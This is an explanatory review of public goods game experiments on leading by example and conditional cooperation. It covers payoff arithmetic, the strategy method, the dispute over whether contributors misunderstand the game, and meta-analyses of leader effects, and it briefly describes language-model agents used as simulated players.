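# Leader demonstration and conditional cooperation in public goods games: what experiments with people and language-model agents show

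## The public goods game and the leader who moves first

In a public goods game, each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides the result equally among all the members, including those who put in nothing. The group earns most when everyone gives everything, but each member earns more by keeping the money. Economists use the game to model larger problems with the same structure, such as tax evasion and cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

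In one variant, a single member gives first, and the others see the amount before they decide. Economists call this leading by example, and some call its effect leader demonstration. The others may follow because many people are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more or when they expect others to. Researchers have studied this in people for decades, and in the last few years they have also begun to use language models as players, partly to find out whether a cheap simulation can substitute for a human experiment.

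### The rules and the arithmetic

*Public Goods*, Ledyard's (1993) survey of the early experiments, starts with a simple version of the game. Four students sit at a table with $5 each. Without talking, each puts some amount between $0 and $5 into an envelope. The experimenter adds up the contributions, doubles the sum and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar contributed therefore returns 50 cents to the contributor and gives 50 cents to each of the other three.

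Most laboratories now use computer screens in place of envelopes, and tokens that participants exchange for cash at the end. The arithmetic is the same. Each of N players starts a round with an endowment of e tokens. Player i contributes cᵢ of them and keeps the rest in a private account. If C is the sum of all contributions, the player's own included, then player i earns

πᵢ = e − cᵢ + m × C

The number m is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each group member receives from each token in the pot. It equals the multiplier divided by the group size.

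Take four players with 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, so that the MPCR is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, used these numbers in a leader experiment that they ran both on language-model agents and on people. Four cases cover most of what matters about the game:

| Contributions | Pot after multiplying | Share per player | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
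| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 64 | 16 | 16 each |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 each |
| 10, 10, 10, 0 | 48 | 12 | 12 for each contributor, 22 for the player who gave nothing |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 4 | 4 for the contributor, 14 for each of the others |

Suppose the other three players give everything. A player who joins them earns 16, and a player who keeps everything earns 22. Now suppose the other three give nothing. Giving 10 leaves the player with 4, and keeping it leaves the player with 10. The gap is 6 tokens both times, because each token given costs 1 and brings back 0.4, whatever the others do. The formula shows the same thing if O stands for the total that the other players contribute:

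πᵢ = e + m × O − (1 − m) × cᵢ

The player has no control over O, and the last term is a loss whenever m is below 1. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the others do. A free rider is a player who contributes nothing regardless of what the others do.

The group as a whole, however, gains when its members give. Together, the N players earn N × e + (N × m − 1) × C, which in the example is 40 + 0.6 × C. Each token in the pot raises the group's total by 0.6, so the total rises from 40 tokens when nobody gives to 64 when everybody gives everything. Giving raises the total as long as m is above 1/N, which means the multiplier is above 1.

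The game is a dilemma only when the MPCR lies between 1/N and 1, or between 0.25 and 1 with four players. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023), a meta-analysis of leader experiments, covers only games in this range. In a four-player game with an MPCR of 0.2, a token in the pot would return only 0.8 tokens to the group, so nobody would have a reason to want contributions. At 1.2, even a purely selfish player would contribute everything.

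If two members of a group of four contribute everything and the others nothing, the two contributors earn 8 tokens each, less than the 10 they would have had if nobody had given. With three full contributors, each of the three earns 12. This matters for conditional cooperation because someone who is willing to give, but not to end up worse off for it, has to estimate how many others will give too.

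### What people do when they play

If all players were selfish and understood the rules, nobody would contribute. This would be true even if the game were repeated, as long as everyone knew which round was the last. Nobody would give in the last round, because there would be no later rounds to influence. Giving in the round before could then not affect what others did in the last, so nobody would give in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

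Experimenters take care to ensure that participants understand the game. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students in Zurich play with 20 tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.4. Play began only after everyone had correctly answered ten control questions about the payoffs. The students sat in separate cubicles and played anonymously, earning about $30 each on average. Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round, so players had little to gain from building goodwill. Other experimenters keep the same four people together throughout, which leaves more room for strategy.

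People typically start by contributing about half of their endowment, then give less as the rounds go by. In the largest count, *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West pooled 237 games from 129 studies with 17,940 participants. Contributions began at 49% of the endowment on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. In the worked example, players would contribute 4.9 tokens in the first round and, if the fall were steady, about 2.7 in the tenth. Their average earnings would fall from 12.9 tokens to 11.6, whereas each would earn 16 if everyone contributed everything. The decline is also very consistent across groups of participants, and Fischbacher and Gächter saw it in all six of their sessions. Researchers disagree about its cause, and the main candidates are conditional cooperation and the gradual learning of a confusing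 game.

An average contribution of half the endowment might come from a group in which everyone gives half, or from one in which two players give everything and two give nothing. In Ledyard's summary, real groups are mixed, with some participants giving nothing, some giving all $5 and others giving something in between. Total contributions are usually 40% to 60% of the maximum.

The level of contributions also depends on the setting. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports on 360 versions of the game, played by 7,100 people recruited online. The versions varied 14 features together, including group size (from 2 to 20 players), the number of rounds and the MPCR. Where players could not punish one another, contributions averaged 73% of the endowment in a first wave of experiments and 74% in a second.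 That is far above the usual figure, but many of these games differed from the plain version. Some let players chat, and in some the money started in the pot and players had to take it out to keep it. Either feature alone may not explain the gap. Still, a start near half the endowment seems to be a feature of the plain laboratory game, not a constant of human generosity. Ledyard made a similar point decades earlier, when he counted at least twelve design choices in the envelope example and noted that at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on contributions for each.

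### Adding a leader

The leader version changes only the order of moves. In *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Gächter and Renner, 2014), the software picked one of four players at random as the leader, who contributed first. The other three, the followers, learned the amount and then decided simultaneously. All four players had the same payoff formula, with an endowment of 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4.

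The leader was chosen at random because Gächter and Renner wanted to measure the effect of the example alone. Leaders outside the laboratory tend to have status, charisma or better information, and any of these might influence people. Yu and Kocher (2020) write in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity* that going first makes the game partly sequential but changes neither the incentives nor the means of enforcement. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, compared a game in which the leader only contributed first with one in which the leader could also exclude others.

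Game theorists predict what purely selfish players would do by backward induction, which means solving the last stage first and then working back to the start. In the second stage, followers cannot change the leader's contribution. Each token a follower contributes still returns only 0.4 to that follower, so each follower keeps everything. A leader who foresees this knows that contributing 10 tokens would leave the leader with 4 and each follower with 14, as in the last row of the table, so the leader gives nothing either. Eisenkopf and Kölpin note that the selfish prediction is the same with or without a leader. If a leader's example does raise contributions, the reason cannot be selfishness among players who all know one another to be selfish.

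The argument depends on every player being selfish and on the leader being sure of it. Suppose instead that the leader expects the followers to respond. Giving 10 tokens costs the leader 6 after the leader's own share of the pot comes back, and every token that a follower adds in response returns 0.4 to the leader. The leader therefore breaks even when the three followers together add 15 tokens that they would otherwise have kept, or 5 each. Researchers can describe such a response by its matching slope, the average number of extra tokens a follower gives for each extra token from the leader. With three followers and an MPCR of 0.4, the break-even slope is 0.6 / (3 × 0.4) = 0.5. Even a thoroughly selfish leader gains by giving if the slope is above 0.5, but loses money if it is below.

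A leader's contribution is therefore weak evidence of generosity, since the leader may be giving to encourage followers to give. Followers' contributions are stronger evidence. In a single-round game, followers move last, so their contributions can't influence anyone, and each token they give lowers their own earnings by 0.6. In a repeated game, a follower might give to keep the leader giving, so the cleanest evidence comes from single-round games or the final round of a series.

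### A language model in a player's seat

A language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. A researcher writes the rules of the game into the prompt, adds what has happened so far and asks for a number, which a short piece of code records as the player's move. A model used in this way is a language-model agent. The prompt can be very short. The one in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) consists of little more than the number of players, an endowment of $20, the payoff rule and a request for a whole number. For repeated games, Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, added a line for each past round, listing what the agent put in, what the other three put in and what the agent earned. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied a related game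 in which a group must reach a target to avert a loss. They also sent the rules and the full history in every round, so the agent's only memory of the game was the prompt. Researchers collect many answers from a model instead of recruiting many participants. The software draws each continuation partly at random, so the same prompt may yield a contribution of 5 tokens one time and 8 the next, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the answers vary. Wang and colleagues used 100 follower agents for each version of their leader game and ran the whole set three times. Repeated answers from one model to one prompt differ only by chance, whereas people differ from one another in lasting ways. For that reason, Teo compared whole distributions of choices and did not pair single agents with single people.

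## Conditional cooperation: what it is and how it is measured

A single contribution shows little about the person who made it. If three members of a group give 10 tokens each and the fourth also gives 10, the fourth may always give 10, or may have given 4 if the others had given 4. The difference is in the player's decision rule, which is how their move depends on what they have seen. A leader's example can influence only a player who responds to others.

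Conditional cooperation is a decision rule in which a player contributes more when others do, or when the player expects them to. Someone who adds only half a token for each extra token from the others is still a conditional cooperator, with a matching slope of 0.5.

### Other reasons to give

Some people give out of altruism, or for the pleasure of giving, which economists call "warm glow". They have no obvious reason to look at what others do, because a token brings the others the same benefit however much is already in the pot. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that theories of altruism and warm glow predict the same contribution however much others give. When people contribute more as others contribute more, their behavior needs a different explanation, such as reciprocity or a dislike of unequal earnings.

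In a repeated game, a selfish player may match the others' contributions just to keep them giving. This strategic giving looks the same as conditional cooperation, but it disappears when the player moves last in a single round.

Imitation and anchoring are harder to rule out. In imitation, people who are unsure what to do copy the others because their choice seems a reasonable guide. In anchoring, people's answers drift towards a number they have just seen, even if it carries no useful information. Both produce contributions that rise with those of the others, so both count as conditional cooperation under a purely behavioural definition. According to a summary of *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, one way to separate the motives is to vary two things that the standard measure does not: how the others' contributions come about and how much the number on the screen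 reveals about them.

### The strategy method

An experimenter could observe a player's decision rule directly only by watching that player respond to many different contributions. This would take many rounds, during which the player might learn something or start to play strategically. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, avoided this problem with a version of the strategy method, which asks players to state in advance what they would do in each possible situation.

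Forty-four students in Zurich, none of them studying economics, played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.4. Everyone first answered ten control questions correctly. Each student then made a one-off contribution without knowing what the others were giving. Next, each student filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens, entering how much they would contribute in each case.

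Either decision could affect a participant's payment. After everyone had finished, a participant threw a four-sided die to select one member of each group. The computer then used that member's table and the other three members' one-off contributions.

Suppose the four one-off contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the die selects the member who gave 10. The other three gave 6 on average, so the computer looks up the row for 6 in the selected member's table. If the entry is 5, the pot holds 4 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each player. The selected member earns 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2. With an entry of 0, that member would have earned 27.2.

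Any row in the table could determine how much money a player contributes, and the selected member in effect moves last in a game played only once. A selfish player who understands this enters zero in all 21 rows. Fischbacher and colleagues therefore took a table in which contributions rise with those of the other members as an unambiguous measure of willingness to cooperate conditionally.

The invented entries below show what each type of table might look like:

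| Average contribution of the others | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect conditional cooperator | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Conditional cooperator who gives somewhat less than the others | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hump-shaped contributor | 0 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Unconditional giver | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### How common each type is

Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators. Only four of them matched the others' average contribution exactly, and most of the rest tended to give less. In total, 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the average they were responding to. Thirteen students, or about 30%, were free riders who entered zero in every row. Six had hump-shaped tables, matching the others up to about 10 tokens and then giving less and less as the others gave more. Of the other three, one offered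 a single token in every row and two had no clear pattern.

The one-off contributions mostly fit this picture. Conditional cooperators gave 8.4 tokens on average and free riders gave 2.0. The free riders' 2.0 is a little odd, because a selfish player loses by giving even if it leads whoever the die selects to give more. Giving three extra tokens raises the average by one, so even a perfect matcher would add only one token, and the player would lose 1.4 tokens overall.

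In their larger study, Fischbacher and Gächter used the same method and found 55% conditional cooperators, 23% free riders and 12% with hump-shaped tables. They could not classify the other 10%. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations. The replications had not all used the same criteria, so they tightened the definitions and reclassified everyone. Conditional cooperation remained the most common pattern, at an average of 62%. Free riding was frequent, and people who gave a substantial amount whatever the others did were very rare.

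The exact share of each type depends on how researchers define the types. The 2001 study counted people as conditional cooperators if their entries had a strong enough rank correlation with the others' contributions, so someone who added one token for every four could qualify, as could someone who matched the others exactly. Some researchers instead report the slope, which better indicates how much a change in others' giving would affect a person's contribution. *The determinants of trust*, a study in six OECD countries, did this with 10 tokens, four players and a multiplier of 1.6, the same numbers as in the worked example of the leader game. However, the slope can be near zero for someone who responds strongly to others, if that person's contributions rise and then fall as others give more.

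### How imperfect matching makes contributions fall

Contributions fall in nearly every repeated game, even if most people are conditional cooperators. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that free riders lower the average, and that conditional cooperators then reduce their own contributions to slightly below what the others give. The table shows each group's average contribution in a small simulation of this process. In every group, the players who respond to others start at 10 tokens out of 20. In the first three groups, they then respond to the average that the other three members gave in the previous round.

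| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four perfect matchers | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Three perfect matchers and one free rider | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Four players who give 90% of what the others gave | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Four players who give 90% of what they expect, with slowly changing expectations | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 6.8 |

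One free rider is enough to make cooperation collapse in a group where everyone else exactly matches the average contribution of the others. Contributions also fall in a group with no free riders if each player gives slightly less than that average, such as 90% of it. This happens even though no player wants cooperation to end and each would keep contributing at a high level if the others did.

The last row uses a belief rule close to the one that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated. Their students filled in the table and also played ten ordinary rounds. In each round they stated what they expected the others to give, with a small payment for accuracy. A student's new expectation was roughly a weighted average of the old one (weight 0.57) and what the others had just given (weight 0.42), so expectations moved a bit less than halfway towards the latest contributions. This gradual adjustment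 slows the decline considerably. The average decline in the 237 games that Burton-Chellew and West pooled lies between those in the last two rows.

Growing pessimism could in principle cause the decline by itself, so Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who held the estimated beliefs but matched them perfectly. Contributions stayed stable at around the initial 8 tokens. They concluded that imperfect matching drives the fall, and that beliefs go down because contributions do. The average table in their data was close to a straight line:

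own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

Someone following this rule would give 5.2 tokens when the others gave 10.

The tables only roughly predicted what each student did in the ten rounds. The slope of a student's table had a correlation of 0.39 with the slope of their contributions against their beliefs in those rounds. Students also cooperated more in the ten rounds than their tables predicted, especially early on. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some may have been trying to keep up other people's expectations, even though the groups changed every round. Filling in the table before or after the ten rounds made no detectable difference to students' answers, which supports the idea that the tables capture something fairly stable.

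### The confusion objection

Players' answers could also be stable because they keep misunderstanding the game in the same way. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested this by having people play with computers. A computer gains nothing from a contribution, so players have no reason to contribute out of fairness or generosity. A player who understands the game and wants to earn as much as possible should always enter zero.

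When playing with computers, the 72 participants instead divided into the same types that earlier researchers had found among people playing with people. Their behaviour with computers was correlated with their behaviour with humans. Those who misunderstood the game cooperated more, and the standard control questions did not ensure that participants understood it. Burton-Chellew said in *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), an Oxford University release, that many supposed conditional cooperators appeared to think that generosity would make them money.

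The mistake is understandable because in some other games, such as those where a project succeeds only if total contributions reach a threshold, the best choice does depend on what others give. A person who confuses the public goods game with one of these will give more when others do, purely out of self-interest. The table may encourage the mistake, since people asked for 21 separate answers may assume that the answers should differ.

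The 2016 study was small and compared its participants with those of earlier experiments. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) had 845 people in Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for a group of humans and once for a group of computers. They told participants that each computer would choose its contribution at random, and required them to click a button confirming they understood that they were in a group with the computer only.

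| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Other patterns | 15% | 15% |
| Average entry, out of 20 tokens | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Participants' average entry when playing with computers was 89% of their average when playing with people. A fair-minded player who understood the game would cooperate conditionally with people and give nothing to computers, but only 7% of participants did this. Another 65% cooperated conditionally with both, and 9% gave nothing to either.

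The result already appears in the first table people filled in, so it can't be explained by people repeating their answers in the second. In the sessions where participants saw one table after the other, 74% of those who began with humans were conditional cooperators in that first table, as were 73% of those who began with computers. Prefilled answers had a surprisingly large effect. Among 64 people whose boxes already contained zeros, 30% contributed nothing when playing with computers. Among another 64 whose boxes contained 20s, only one person did. Changing the entries cost no money, so a sizeable part of the behaviour seems to come from how the screen looks.

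The 7% figure probably exaggerates the case somewhat, because it excludes anyone who gave computers even one token, including people who gave much more to humans. Of those who cooperated with humans, only 24% entered the same 21 numbers for computers, so most of them distinguished between the two in some way. The small gap between the averages is harder to dismiss.

Another possibility is that people understand the payoffs but treat computers as social partners out of habit. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* reports that in a related two-player game, the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated about as often with a computer as with a human, but defected 16% more against a roulette wheel. If people respond to computers as they do to humans, then a computer is a poor control. But the players in that experiment knew nothing about how the computer made its choices. The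 Lausanne participants knew that their computers chose at random, much like a roulette wheel, and most still cooperated. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin add that if people can wrongly apply a social habit to computers, they can also wrongly apply it to strangers in a laboratory, in which case the table doesn't measure a considered preference with human partners either.

### The dispute over how many people are confused

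Guangrong Wang, Jianbiao Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, ran a modified version of the 2016 experiment. Participants had to answer every question in a quiz correctly before they could start. Afterwards, only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in the other failed a test of understanding. Wang, Li and colleagues argued that social preferences explain contributions to people, and that contributions to computers may come mainly from social norms.

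Two groups of critics replied within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of participants in the second study had also answered the comprehension question from 2016 incorrectly. That question was whether the amount that earns a player the most depends on what others contribute, and the correct answer is no. Guangrong Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the rest of the group gives 30 units in total, and the correct answer is zero.

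A player can get the first question right and the second wrong. They might see that free riding pays when the others have given 30, yet believe that it would not pay in other cases, or that their own contribution can influence the others within the same round. That kind of confusion would produce a rising table. But the 2016 question is easy to misread, because a player's earnings depend on what others give even though the best contribution does not. The true share of confused players is probably well above 4% and below 74%. Strømland and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,042 participants in which about 40% failed a question similar to the one from 2024 after passing a quiz.

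Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that without a comparison group that received fewer questions and less feedback, nobody can tell whether the quiz reduced confusion. They added that measured confusion changes with the wording, for instance when players take from a pot instead of giving to it. In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Guangrong Wang and colleagues answered that experimenters should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation. This is sensible advice for future experiments, but it does not settle how to interpret the tables from earlier ones.

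Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, varied the financial incentives of the game. They identified a quarter of their participants as strong conditional cooperators, who matched others' contributions only when doing so made the group better off overall. A confused player would be unlikely to follow this rule, so the result is good evidence that at least a substantial minority understand what they are doing.

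Confusion is also a rival explanation for why contributions fall. Players who don't know the best strategy may try different amounts, notice that they earn more when they give less, and adjust. Burton-Chellew and West used their 237 games to compare the rates of decline that the two explanations predict, and learning from payoffs did better. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separately varied whether players could learn from their own earnings and whether they could respond to what groupmates gave. Contributions fell most when players had information about their earnings, whether or not they also had information about the others.

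Learning alone cannot explain the decline in contributions, though. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment by Andreoni in which contributions recovered after a restart, which should not happen if players had simply learned that giving loses money. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compares the standard game with one in which players had limited information, and concludes that simple learning cannot produce the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators. Learning and conditional cooperation may well operate in the same group, since a player who learns to give less also lowers the average that others respond to.

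### Responding to one leader instead of an average

In Fischbacher and colleagues' table, participants respond to the average contribution of three other people, whereas a follower in a leader game sees one person's contribution and does not know what the other followers will do. Cartwright and Lovett (2013), in *Leadership and conditional cooperation in public good games*, compared the two situations with 96 participants at the University of Kent. They had reason to expect a difference. If people cooperate because they dislike unequal earnings, matching a single leader is certain to remove inequality only with that leader, and a follower who matches may earn less than followers who don't.

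Each participant filled in tables for three games, with MPCRs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. In all three games, 65 people responded to a leader's contribution and 31 responded to an average contribution. The slopes below are for conditional cooperators only.

| MPCR | Conditional cooperators, one leader | Conditional cooperators, group average | Matching slope, one leader | Matching slope, group average |
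|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48% | 42% | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 71% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 54% | 71% | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The share of conditional cooperators did not differ significantly between the two versions at any MPCR. Among people whose first game had an MPCR of 0.4, which gives the cleanest comparison, the shares were 72% with a leader and 71% with an average. Cartwright and Lovett suggest that players treat everyone else in the game as a single person, which would make the two versions look the same to them.

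People seem about as likely to respond to a leader as to a group, but they may respond somewhat less strongly. In that same first game, conditional cooperators added 0.64 tokens for each token from a leader and 0.80 for each token in the group average. The difference between these slopes was not significant, but the comparison rests on about 40 people. Across all three games, a simple test found lower slopes with a leader at an MPCR of 0.4, but the difference lost significance once Cartwright and Lovett controlled for the order of the games.

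At an MPCR of 0.2, each token contributed reduces the group's total earnings, yet more than 40% of participants gave more when others did. This seems to conflict with Fallucchi and colleagues' finding that strong conditional cooperators match others' contributions only when the group gains. Both results can hold if the broader category used in Kent includes people who reciprocate or copy without working out whether anyone benefits.

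Leaders responded much more to the MPCR than followers did. Their average contribution rose from 3.9 tokens at an MPCR of 0.2 to 6.3 at 0.4 and 8.5 at 0.8. Cartwright and Lovett calculated from the followers' actual tables that a purely selfish leader would have earned the most by giving nothing at 0.2 or 0.4 and all 20 tokens at 0.8. This fits the break-even slope for a leader with three followers, which is 0.5 at an MPCR of 0.4 but only about 0.08 at 0.8. Yet at 0.8, leaders classified as free riders from their own tables gave just 3.3 tokens on average, compared with 9.3 for conditional cooperators, so most free riders missed the chance to earn more by setting a good example.

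## How much a leader's example changes contributions

Followers who match part of what a leader gives can raise or lower a group's contributions, depending on how much the leader gives and how much the group would have given without one. To find the overall effect, researchers compare groups with a leader to groups that play the same game without one. Most of these experiments have only a dozen or so groups of each kind, and their results conflict. Two meta-analyses have combined the results.

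### The average effect

Eisenkopf and Kölpin found 48 candidate studies through databases, reference lists and a request to a mailing list of experimental economists. They kept experiments in which at least some groups had a randomly chosen member as leader and groups kept the same members for the whole session. Random choice matters because people who volunteer to lead may be more generous than others. Twenty studies met these conditions, and researchers supplied data on every individual decision for 14 of them. Ten of the 14 took place in Germany.

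Eleven of the studies also had leaderless groups, which makes 369 groups in all, 190 with a leader and 179 without. The averages below for groups with a leader also include the three studies that had no leaderless groups.

| | Average contribution, % of endowment |
|---|---|
| Groups without a leader | 37.9 |
| Groups with a leader | 50.7 |
| Leaders only | 59.6 |
| Followers only | 47.8 |

Followers gave about 10 percentage points more than players in leaderless groups, so the increase does not come only from the leaders' own generosity.

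From the 11 studies that included groups both with and without a leader, Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimated that having a leader raises contributions by 12.7 points. The estimate fell to 11.0 points when they controlled for features such as group size and the MPCR, and stayed there when they also allowed for other differences between studies. The 95% interval around 11.0 runs from about 6 to 16 points. With four players, 10 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, an 11-point rise means that players contribute 1.1 more tokens and earn about 0.7 more on average.

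Groups with a leader gave more in eight of the 11 studies and less in three, with differences ranging from about −8 to +31 points. The average is about 10 points if each study has equal weight. Eisenkopf was an author of three of the studies, which supply 164 of the 369 groups and include the two largest effects. The other eight average about 6 points. This may be because Eisenkopf's experiments mostly used groups of three, in which leaders seem to have more influence. Eisenkopf and Kölpin reran their analysis with each study left out in turn and reported no change to the main result, but the true effect in a typical four-player game could easily be smaller than 11 points.

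The number of independent groups is probably a little lower than 369. Eichenseer (2019), in *Leadership in Social Dilemmas*, notes that Rivas and Sutter reused the leaderless groups from Güth and colleagues' experiment. The meta-analysis lists 14 leaderless groups with the same average under both studies, so it seems to count them twice.

Eichenseer's dissertation also contains an early meta-analysis of nine experiments, seven of which are among the 11. Having a leader raised contributions by a statistically significant 0.38 standard deviations (p = 0.009). Tests showed no sign of publication bias, though Eichenseer warns that they can miss it when there are so few studies.

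### Changes over time and with group size

In the pooled data, the effect of a leader's example did not wear off over the rounds. Contributions fell by roughly 1 point a round in groups without a leader, and by about half a point less per round in groups with one. In the regressions with controls, the gap between the two kinds of group starts at about 8 points and reaches about 13 by the tenth round. Leaders also didn't cut their contributions faster than followers did, as they might have if they had tired of giving more than everyone else.

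The finding that contributions decline more slowly in groups with a leader depends on a single large study, by Eisenkopf and Walter. Without it, the difference in decline is no longer significant, although groups with a leader still give more. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the effect lasts for 10 or 20 rounds, but weaker evidence that it grows.

Having a leader also made contributions within a group slightly more alike. Their standard deviation was about 19 points without a leader and 2 to 3 points lower with one. This result is fragile too, because it disappears if Eisenkopf and Walter's data are left out, and its simplest version also disappears if Güth and colleagues' data are left out.

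In the meta-analysis's regressions, the benefit of having a leader shrinks as groups get larger, although the abstract states that it grows. Each additional member is associated with a rise in total contributions of about 12 points in leaderless groups but only 7 in groups with a leader. The estimated benefit of a leader is therefore about 17 points with three players, 11 with four and close to zero with six. Eisenkopf and Kölpin also write in their discussion that a leader's effect decreases in larger groups.

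Leaders give more in larger groups, but followers respond to them less. For each extra token the leader contributes, a follower adds about 0.75 tokens in a group of three and 0.54 in a group of six.

The evidence that a leader's effect varies with group size is weak. Only 42 of the 369 groups had six members, and they came from two studies with very different MPCRs. In one of the two, six-player groups without a leader already gave 77% of their endowment, which left little room for a leader to raise contributions.

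### How closely followers match

Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimated a matching slope of 0.68 to 0.71 across all 14 studies, depending on which other variables they controlled for. When they left out the three studies that had no leaderless groups, the slope was 0.69 to 0.72.

Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, describes the same behaviour with a different number: followers give on average about 79% of what the leader gives. This may look like a disagreement, but a ratio and a slope measure different things. In groups that keep the same leader, the simplest regression in the meta-analysis is

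follower's contribution = 8.9% of endowment + 0.676 × leader's contribution

The 8.9% is what an average follower would give if the leader gave nothing, so the ratio is higher than the slope at every level of giving. The table applies the equation to a game with four players, 10 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4.

| Leader gives | Each follower gives | Follower's gift as % of leader's | Leader earns | Each follower earns |
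|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | – | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 112% | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 85% | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 79% | 12.8 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 77% | 13.2 | 15.5 |

A ratio of 79% and a slope of 0.68 can therefore describe the same followers. The slope better predicts how their contributions would change if a leader gave more.

### Whether leading pays

With three followers and an MPCR of 0.4, leaders break even when the matching slope is 0.5. If each follower adds s tokens for one more token from the leader, the leader's earnings change by

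−0.6 + 1.2 × s

In a four-player game with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.4, the leader breaks even if each follower gives, on average, 0.5 tokens more for each extra token the leader gives. With a slope of 0.676, the leader gains 0.21 tokens for each token given. The break-even slope is also 0.5 in three-player games with an MPCR of 0.5. About two thirds of the groups with a leader in the meta-analysis played one of these two versions.

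The same extra token is worth more to the followers. Each receives a share of a larger pot but puts in only 0.676 of a token, so each gains about 0.53, more than twice as much as the leader. The last two columns of the table therefore both rise, and the gap between them widens. A leader who gives all 10 tokens earns 2.1 more than a leader who gives nothing, but 2.3 less than each of their followers. Gächter and Renner call the leader's lower earnings the "leader's curse".

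If everyone gave the average amounts in the meta-analysis, a leader would earn 12.2 tokens, a follower 13.3 and a player in a leaderless group 12.3. Leaders would lose almost nothing by leading, and followers would get nearly all of the benefit. This fits Eichenseer's finding that leaders are usually no worse off than the average player in a game without a leader.

Leaders can do less well in single experiments. Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann (2018), in *Leadership with Individual Rewards and Punishments*, kept the same leader for 20 rounds. Zhang, Elvis and colleagues (2024), in *Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?*, drew a new leader at random in each of 32 rounds. Both used groups of four, 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. The table gives average earnings per round.

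| | Leaders | Followers | Players in leaderless groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gürerk and colleagues | 24.4 | 26.3 | 26.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20.3 | 26.0 | 22.8 |

In the second experiment, leaders gave 11.9 tokens on average and followers gave 6.2, or 52% of the leader's amount. Leading was costly, but because the role rotated, a player would bear that cost in about one round out of four and benefit from someone else's example in the other three. Average earnings across both roles were 24.6, higher than in the leaderless groups. A fixed leader would bear the cost every round and never benefit from another leader's example. Rotation may also have a drawback, since both meta-analyses associate changing leaders with lower contributions or a weaker effect.

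### Why the slope is not purely causal

The calculation above treats the slope as how much more followers would give if the leader gave one more token, but in a repeated game, part of the slope may have other causes. Experimenters choose the leader at random, but the leader decides how much to give, and that decision depends on how the followers have behaved. Suppose two followers give very little in the third round. The leader responds by giving less in the fourth, and the same two followers again give little, as they would have done anyway. Leaders' and followers' contributions then rise and fall together even if no follower pays attention to the leader. Some of the matching may also be strategic, in which case it would disappear in a single-round game.

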